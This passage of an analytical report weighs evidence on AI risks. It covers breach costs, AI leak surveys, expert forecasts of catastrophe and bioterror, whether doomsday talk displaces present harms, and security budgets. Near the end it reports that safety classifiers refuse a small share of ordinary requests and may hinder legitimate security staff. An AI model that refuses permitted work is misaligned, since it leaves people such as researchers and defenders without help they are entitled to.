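Prompt injection looks unusually expensive here, but the figure comes from few cases. About 126 organisations reported an AI incident. The two most common types, cloud misconfigurations and compromised connections, each affected about 34 of them (27%), so prompt injection affected at most about 34.

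Two large cases can change the ranking in a group of 34 prompt injection victims. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) gives the largest breach in the study as 115,380 records. At IBM's average of $192 per customer record, that breach would cost about $22 million. If two of the 34 victims lost that much and the other 32 lost $4.88 million each, the group would average $5.89 million, even though nearly all of them lost slightly less than the typical $4.99 million.

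The same limit on size makes IBM's overall average of $4.99 million too low to use as the expected cost of a breach for a company with tens of millions of customers. A study capped at 115,380 records leaves out cases like Chat & Ask AI, whose database held messages from more than 25 million people. If 99 breaches cost $5 million each and the hundredth costs $500 million, the average is $9.95 million, nearly twice what it would be without the large one.

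Some victims reported prompt injection attacks, which also fits the earlier suspicion that most such attacks never reach the press. However, the victims classified their own incidents and may have defined prompt injection differently.

### Why the cost gives no probability

Like the case reports, IBM's study leaves out organisations that had no breach, so it doesn't give a breach rate. If the 602 breached organisations came from a population of 6,020, the chance of a breach was 10% and the expected loss was about $499,000 per organisation. If they came from a population of 60,200, the chance was 1% and the expected loss was about $49,900. IBM's data fit both equally well. Verizon's count of more than 22,000 breaches also leaves out organisations that had none.

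The 21% for attacks on AI is likewise a share of breached organisations only. In the two imaginary populations, 2.1% or 0.21% of companies would have had both a breach and an attack on their AI. The rise from 13% does not prove that such attacks became more common, because Ponemon studies a different set of organisations each year, and the share would also rise if other kinds of breach became rarer.

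Emerging Europe reports further weaknesses from the study's own account of its methods. The researchers chose organisations by judgement, not at random, and think they included too many with mature security programmes. They extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records. They also didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.

Attackers in the study used AI in about a quarter of malicious breaches, and those breaches cost $6.04 million on average, compared with $5.03 million for malicious breaches without AI. They mostly involved deepfake impersonations and AI-written malware, so the victim need not have used AI. ASIS International seems to have mistaken the $6 million figure for the average of all breaches. Shadow AI played a part in security incidents at 43% of the organisations, up from 20%. The 43% is not a leak rate, because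 only 49% of those incidents led to lost or compromised data.

Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, 8% more than breaches in general. That doesn't show that unapproved tools caused the extra cost, because a company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to detect a breach.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI. It traces many of these breaches to ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding systems, which agrees with the case reports. But the 92% would be more persuasive next to a figure for organisations without such a breach. Among all 602 organisations, only 40% applied such controls, so lacking them was common even where nobody attacked the AI.

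### Surveys of security staff

Surveys that include companies without a breach could supply the missing rate, but the available ones disagree widely. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, 47% of security leaders said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool (Coker, November 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*). BlackFog sells technology to stop data leaving a company (Smith, 2026, *Blackfog*), so it benefits from a high number. Coker doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how BlackFog chose them.

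Other surveys produced higher figures with broader or different questions. Digitalisation World's *AI data leaks impact 68% of organisations* reports that 68% had leaks because employees shared sensitive information with AI tools. In Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Greater CISO Appreciation for Scope of AI Threat* (2026), 99% of respondents had at least one security incident in 2025 involving an AI tool or any other software rented over the internet. We can infer almost nothing about AI from the 99% figure, because almost every large company uses such software and a small incident counts as much as a disaster.

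Even the 47% is hard to interpret, because "exposure" could mean a stolen customer list or an employee pasting one paragraph into a chatbot. Only 48% of BlackFog's respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. Some of the others may have had exposures without knowing it, and some who reported an exposure may have been guessing what data it involved.

The most useful result is probably that 77% of the reported incidents involved a tool the company had approved. If that figure is right, about 36% of the organisations had an exposure through an approved tool, which banning unapproved tools would not have prevented. Written rules don't seem to be enough either. About 98% of the organisations had a policy on AI use, but only 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls.

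Employees' own answers suggest that unapproved AI use is widespread. In an earlier BlackFog (2026) survey, carried out by the polling firm Sapio Research in November 2025, 49% of 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff said they used AI tools their employer had not approved. Kiteworks (2026), which also sells data security, surveyed 459 people in the second quarter of 2026, and 65% said their organisation had discovered staff using unapproved AI tools with company data. The two figures are compatible, since one such employee is enough for a respondent to answer yes to the Kiteworks question. They also roughly agree with Verizon's logs, in which nearly a third of employees regularly used personal AI accounts on company devices.

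### Interviews about self-hosting

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations for an average of 79 minutes each. All 25 worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, and had used language models. The researchers come from universities and research institutes and had no security product to sell. They found 10 participants through their own contacts, nine through LinkedIn and six through other participants, and paid none of them.

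All but one distrusted the companies that provide language models, and they rated the impact of a leak as high because their teams handle material such as patient records and financial transactions. Almost all thought it easy to reduce the risk by running models on their own organisation's computers, yet 19 of the 25 people in the study said that their security teams used commercial cloud models.

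Self-hosting would have kept prompts away from the three hosting companies where Dragos caught thieves. But one interviewee pointed out that a model on the company's own server is still a target, as Wiz's decoys were. Another interviewee had found a misconfigured Copilot that gave access to all employees' salaries, a leak that has more to do with access rights than with where the model runs.

The participants were more worried about relying too much on models than about leaks. A manager described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Conventional tools raise too many false alarms, whereas a model that analysts trust too readily may dismiss a real break-in. Many participants also brought up prompt injection, which Thurner and colleagues had not included in their list of risks.

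Interviews with 25 volunteers, mostly from western Europe, can't show what share of the profession holds these views. They are better at explaining how security staff think, and the last seven produced no substantial new themes. Leaks are also a leading worry in larger polls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) presents a survey by Darktrace, another security company, of more than 1,500 security leaders. Exposure of sensitive data was their most common major concern about AI use, at 61%.

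Security staff answer such surveys about their own organisations, so the results can't show whether they consider leaks more important than biological weapons. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about both kinds of danger. They had 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, including loss of privacy, terrorist use of AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated the existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones such as loss of privacy, but much more damaging. Voters rated misuse as more likely and more harmful than the researchers did.

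The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit organisation where several of the survey's authors worked, funded the survey. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and 120 responded (1.5%), so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. The ratings don't show which danger is worse overall, because respondents marked points on a scale instead of giving probabilities and numbers of deaths.

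### The 20% chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest well-known estimates. Axios cited them in a July 2026 article about AI leaders' fear of a killer pathogen. The study's panel consisted of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

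Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as a global collapse of democracy.

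If governments and companies took no new measures, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective measures, both averages fell to about 12%. These probabilities should not be added together, as Axios's report of a 12% chance of one and "another 12%" of the other might suggest, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a biological weapon could belong in both.

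Both figures cover more than engineered epidemics, because the weapons category also includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it did more than $100 billion in damage, and many smaller ones together might too. At IBM's average cost, about 20,000 ordinary data breaches would reach that threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

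The panel also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. Even with those measures, it gave all 24 at least a 5% chance, including loss of privacy and security weaknesses in AI systems. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would then be at least 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation because the same disaster could count under several headings. Still, many panel members might have given lower estimates if they had first seen what those estimates imply together.

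A few very high values can greatly raise an average, whether of opinions or of costs. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the mean estimate of existential risk was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The study also put the question to language models, and their answers clustered much more closely, around 10%. These answers are not independent evidence, because models learn from what people have written on the subject.

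Saeri and colleagues' choice of experts probably also raised the estimates. Some experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, so people who work on AI weapons judged the danger from AI weapons. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

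### Forecasts of an epidemic

The most relevant forecasts for biological misuse come from a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Each then gave new estimates assuming that models had reached certain abilities or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

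| Who answered | Assumption | Median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, 2025 study | None | 0.3% |
| 46 experts, 2025 study | Models match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| 46 experts, 2025 study | Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 46 experts, 2025 study | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| 65 forecasters, later survey | None; they knew the Active Site results | 0.2% |

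The rise in the medians from 0.3% to 1.5% and the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% belong to different scenarios, though people sometimes quote them as one sequence. The fall also assumes demanding safeguards, which combine protection against jailbreaks with laws that require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute's summary also mentions a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. Anyone can still download capable models, so 0.4% is not an estimate for present conditions.

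Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is therefore 1.5%.

Later forecasters did not accept that conclusion. In a new survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak, causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although models had already passed the virology test. Some of the difference may be because the two surveys had different participants. But the second group may also have concluded that a good score on a written test matters less than the first group had thought.

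The second survey also let the institute compare some predictions with actual results. Before the Active Site trial reported, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. These forecasters greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory, whereas another set had expected models to improve on written tests more slowly than they did.

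Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how much the results had surprised them, but reasonable if they thought the main danger came from trained people rather than novices. The question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, which could happen without any model.

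Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than the experts did, which gives some reason to trust their lower estimates of catastrophe. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes an earlier tournament in which superforecasters mostly gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. But the groups in the newer survey were small, and the institute cautions against drawing firm conclusions from a single trial. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards, not far below everyone else's estimates.

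*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers separately. In its scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.15% to 1.0% and causes another 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per attack, a figure at least as uncertain as the probability. Reviewers of the estimate gave similar medians but a wide range.

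### Which numbers are more reliable

If the Delphi panel's 21% were spread evenly over five years, it would be about 4.6% a year, some 15 times the baseline risk of an epidemic in the 2025 study. Much of that gap comes from the panel's broader definition of catastrophe, and some from averaging the answers of worried specialists. For biological misuse, the epidemic forecasts are the better guide because they concern a specific event and are given as medians. They are still very uncertain. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

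IBM's figures come from real events, and a company can compare them with its own accounts or with insurance claims. Insurers also know how many of their customers had no breach, so their records could supply the missing breach rate, at least for companies that buy insurance. The main weakness of IBM's study is how Ponemon chose its sample, which a better survey could fix.

A better survey can't do the same for forecasts of catastrophe, and waiting for events to test them would take too long. Even 50 years without a major human-caused epidemic would not show whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%, because the chance of 50 such years is 86% at the lower rate and 47% at the higher.

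Forecasters can, however, build a track record on questions that can be answered sooner. After seeing the Active Site results, the 65 forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. A much higher success rate with current models would show that the forecasters were still underestimating AI. It should also raise their estimate of the epidemic risk, because their median estimate was 1.3% a year if half the novices succeeded.

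## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Reading about an AI catastrophe does not seem to make people much less worried about the harms AI already causes. It is less clear whether such talk displaces discussion of those harms in news and politics, because most studies count which topics received attention, which can't show whether one topic displaced another. Breaches and outages get little coverage, but so does extinction, and jobs and political deception get far more than either.

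Critics often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that people who hear about catastrophe care less about present harms. Researchers can test this by showing catastrophe stories to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't shown the stories. The second is that catastrophe takes up news coverage and parliamentary time that present harms would otherwise get. Researchers can test this by counting news stories and parliamentary debates on each topic over several years, to see whether one topic gets less attention as the other gets more. The third is that talk of catastrophe diverts money and staff, which only budgets and staffing records can test. Any of these claims could be true without the others; for example, a minister who worries about both dangers may still have time for only one bill.

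### The 2023 dispute

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models. In May many leading researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* soon replied in an editorial that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

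*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects the main versions of the complaint that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. *Nature*'s editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention to go to misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

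These critics were mostly concerned with bias, labour and surveillance. Their privacy concerns overlap with data leakage, but they hardly mentioned outages. Security practitioners, who deal with breaches and outages at work, argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those failures. Academics seem to have written much less about this. A UK House of Lords committee came close to the practitioners' argument, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee found fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks.

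Both sides also used "catastrophe" to mean more than a biological attack. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, people misusing AI and AI systems pursuing their own goals, and note that the second is more prominent in the literature. Evidence from this dispute therefore applies only loosely to biological misuse.

### Experiments on individual concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

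Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about one topic: existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The texts came from real news items, and the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that any difference in the answers would come from the content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Not every study included every question.

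The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none.

| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
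| The same (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, but only one increase was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of that many tests would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

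The exception is the May result for impact, which narrowly missed the threshold. The effect could be real, since biased software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. But it did not reappear in the larger June study, and the plain average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if existential harm means extinction, and it suggests that the ratings reflect how seriously people take a subject rather than how many people they think it would hurt.

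*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the stronger claim that worries about different AI dangers usually reinforce each other. The February increase for present harms fits this claim, but the effect was weaker in June. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

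That caution is right, because participants saw five headlines once, and someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might react differently. The main results also come from ratings on separate scales, so participants could express one concern without giving up another, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The present harms that worried participants most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments provide little evidence about leaks and outages.

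Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns centred on existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization", while public concern rises when people hear about effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Several of them work for advocacy groups and want to know which messages move people, so they had little reason to play down a message that worked.

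### Space in the news

Existential harms get a modest share of news coverage of AI harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the harms mentioned in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 7.2% mentioned an existential one, 50.6% mentioned societal harms such as lost jobs and political deception, and 13.6% mentioned privacy problems.

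These figures leave out the category that contains security failures and outages, because GPT-4o recognised only about half of the examples the researchers had assigned to that category. The best evidence on these failures and outages is a smaller sample of 1,060 summaries that two of the researchers sorted by hand.

| Kind of harm | Summaries in the sample |
|---|---|
| Economic | 140 |
| Deception and manipulation | 100 |
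| Privacy | 72 |
| Existential | 38 |
| Security of AI systems | 29 |
| Disruption of service | 6 |

The security and disruption categories together total 35, about as many as existential harms. Adding privacy brings the total to 107, but that category also includes harms such as cloning a person's voice from social media posts. Catastrophic misuse has no separate category either, because the researchers counted help with chemical and biological weapons under content safety.

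The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that privacy and security was one of the two least reported categories in all six countries it covers, while malicious use appeared in 31% to 39% of articles. This is weaker support for the security practitioners than it first seems, because malicious use here includes disinformation, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the researchers mention biological weapons only as a rare example. Coverage of bioterrorism probably did not crowd out stories about leaks.

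Low coverage of present harms doesn't prove that talk of catastrophe crowds them out, because companies often keep leaks quiet and short outages quickly stop being news. A better test is whether coverage of present harms fell after people began talking about extinction. Two studies compare coverage before and after ChatGPT. One of them, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), found that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that vague references to "AI risks" also became more common. Since danger of all kinds received more coverage, extinction could have received more attention without present harms receiving less.

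Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, come closer to a direct test. They read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, up to October 2023, and judged whether each one's main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. Near-term risks received more emphasis from 2022 onwards, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe crowded them out. But the sample is small and comes from one country, and we can't know what the newspapers would have printed without the extinction debate.

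### Space in politics

There is less evidence about politicians. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a study of British parliamentary speeches on AI from 2015 to 2022, a period that ends just before the dispute began. No comparable count seems to exist for later years.

Campaigners have since won attention for the risk of extinction. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three policy advisers at ControlAI gathered 125 signatures from British parliamentarians in sixteen months for a statement recognising the risk of extinction from AI. The group also led efforts that produced two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment in the Commons. The assessment, which recommends giving ControlAI more money, doesn't cover what else Parliament might have discussed in that time.

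In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda, though none of the six titles mentions breaches or outages. Leach criticizes the mix of witnesses. Most of the 21 represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. Industry could have that influence whether a hearing was about catastrophic risks or data security.

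Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest academic case that governance agendas hide documented harms. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, they argue that the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit and G7 Hiroshima process prioritized technical safety and speculative catastrophes, although researchers had already documented many other harms. They blame private interests, geopolitics and the weak representation of the communities that suffer most.

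One review covered 167 papers on the risks of large AI models to show what policy agendas had missed. Among harms to individuals, 22.2% of the papers discussed cybersecurity and 16.8% discussed privacy, while only two papers (1.2%) discussed extreme or catastrophic risks. The review calls the difference between this research and the policy debate a "visibility gap".

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues measured only one side of that gap, because they counted topics in research papers but not in the summit's or the G7's documents. Their search also left out books and reports from outside academic publishing, where much of the writing on catastrophe appears. The number of papers on a danger shows how much researchers have studied it, which is a poor guide to its size when the danger is new. Their argument is more convincing as a criticism of two international meetings than of AI policy as a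 whole.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues restate the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

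Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and that those industries usually played down their risks. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. Google took a Gemini feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

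They reject the second premise as a general rule because attention isn't fixed, though they concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

They are right that the critics have given little evidence of cause and effect. But much of their own evidence consists of single examples, and one governor's choices can't show what legislators elsewhere neglected. One co-author also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

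If something did push present harms aside, economic competition is a more likely cause than fear of extinction. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes how talk of innovation and rivalry between countries overtook the debates on both long-term safety and ethics. At the Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

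The claim about money and staff needs different evidence, and the best is actual spending and legislation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticizes a leading argument for existential risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on the subject, but a charity's income doesn't show that any company cut its security budget. The two concerns also don't always need different specialists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI security as a field that adapts the concerns of safety researchers to present-day systems.

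### The reverse charge

People who worry about catastrophe can make the reverse accusation, that talk of present harms crowds out catastrophic risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay replying to the *Nature* editorial, complains that critics want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future, and asks why we shouldn't care about both. The political version of this charge is that everyday security lets governments do something useful while avoiding harder questions. A government can use its existing agencies to promote better passwords and require companies to report breaches. Deciding whether a company may release a model that could help someone make a virus means confronting a powerful industry and perhaps falling behind other countries.

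*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) offers some evidence of the pattern. It finds that safety concerns in African AI policy are overwhelmingly near-term, and that longer-term ones, such as the concentration of power and dependence on foreign infrastructure, are less visible. But these policies focus mainly on economic development and treat safety of any kind shallowly. A government with few AI developers of its own may also have good reason to start with the harms its citizens already face, so the pattern isn't proof of evasion.

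Newsom's decisions fit the reverse charge, that attention to present harms crowds out catastrophic risks, at least as well as they fit Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the critics. He approved rules on a visible present harm and rejected rules on a catastrophic one, partly because the rejected rules might burden California's AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not address dangers from smaller ones. That is a reasonable objection to the bill, but it doesn't justify leaving the largest models unregulated.

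## Budgets and laws

Companies worldwide spend far more on protecting their computer systems than governments and charities spend on preventing AI-assisted weapons, and the money comes from different budgets. There is therefore little sign that fear of catastrophe has taken money from everyday security. The two concerns are more likely to compete inside a few small organisations, such as the government institutes that test models for several dangers. The split is sharper in law, where recent statutes on powerful models deal mainly with catastrophe and older laws on data protection and resilience cover most leaks and outages.

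### Company spending

The research firm Gartner (2026) expects spending on products for securing AI to reach $2.84 billion in 2026, up 83% from 2025, and $4.78 billion in 2027. These products include gateways between a company's applications and the models they call, and software that controls how staff use AI tools. Gartner forecasts about $247.5 billion in spending on all information security in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026). Spending on products for securing AI would equal about 1.1% of that.

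The small share doesn't prove that companies neglect the problem, because some of the money they spend on ordinary security also protects AI systems. Most of the leaks described earlier came through stolen keys, open storage or overly broad access rights, which ordinary security measures can fix. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection. Spending on AI security is also growing much faster than the market as a whole, whose growth Software Strategies Blog puts at 12.7% for 2026.

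Fear of powerful models may be raising everyday security budgets. IBM found that 85% of the breached organisations in its study planned to spend more on security tools and governance in response to frontier models, the most capable models available. More than half planned to buy AI security and governance tools after their breach. These are only plans, and organisations that have not had a breach may feel less urgency. Still, we would expect the opposite finding if worry about advanced AI drew companies' money away from ordinary defences.

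### Governments and foundations

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, among other work. The science ministry, which funds it, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million.

The addition was part of a larger package. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) itemises £621 million of spending, two-thirds of it for security. The table combines these figures with those in Ingham (2026), *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*.

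| Security programme | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100m national laboratory | £165m | 40% |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 29% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | 14% |

The Chancellor's package gives more to biosecurity than to the two cyber programmes, which get £130 million combined (Stan 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The gap is wider if we count the resources, worth up to £200 million, that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory. But the package is a poor measure of the government's overall priorities, because it leaves out existing spending on cyber defence and public health.

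The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). That money is part of the funding for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts at $55 million.

There are several proposals to enlarge CAISI, and they differ widely.

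| Proposal | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| Bill approved by the House science committee, for 2027–2032 | $20m |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $28m |
| Estimate by the think tank IFP of what its tasks require | at least $84m |
| Discussion draft of a broader AI bill, for 2027–2029 | $100m |

The administration's request would pay for testing of both cyber and chemical or biological threats (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP estimated that CAISI was operating on $15 million, which is more than the appropriation, perhaps because the estimate included other funds. The $100 million figure is from Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. Both bills would only authorise spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

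The Active Site laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million. Repeating it every six months, as METR suggests, would cost $3.8 million a year, or 38% of CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

Charities pay for a good deal of research on catastrophic risk. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in one round of grants for technical AI safety. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Biosecurity grants are harder to count as spending on AI risk, because disease monitoring and better protective equipment would also help against a natural epidemic.

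Companies pay for data security because they keep most of the benefit of preventing a leak. If a company helped prevent an epidemic, it would bear the cost alone but share the benefit with its competitors and everyone else, so charities and governments pay for biosecurity instead. We should therefore expect a large private market for data security even if engineered diseases were the greater danger.

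### What safeguards cost AI developers

AI developers don't seem to publish separate budgets for biology and cyber safeguards, but Anthropic has given some figures for its filters. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check prompts and answers for help with dangerous weapons. These increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A redesigned version, published in January 2026, needed only about 1% more computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Amodei wrote in the same month that the filters accounted for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models.

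Even at the lower refusal rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, mostly from people whose work resembles the forbidden kind, such as virologists.

Anthropic's split release of November 2026 shows another drawback. Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the public version, Fable, has strong cyber and biological safeguards. A company's security staff may want a model to look for flaws in their own software, which requires many of the same skills as an attack. Unless Anthropic approves their organisation, the safeguards that hinder attackers may also hinder these staff. Small companies with no dedicated security team seem the least likely to apply for approval.

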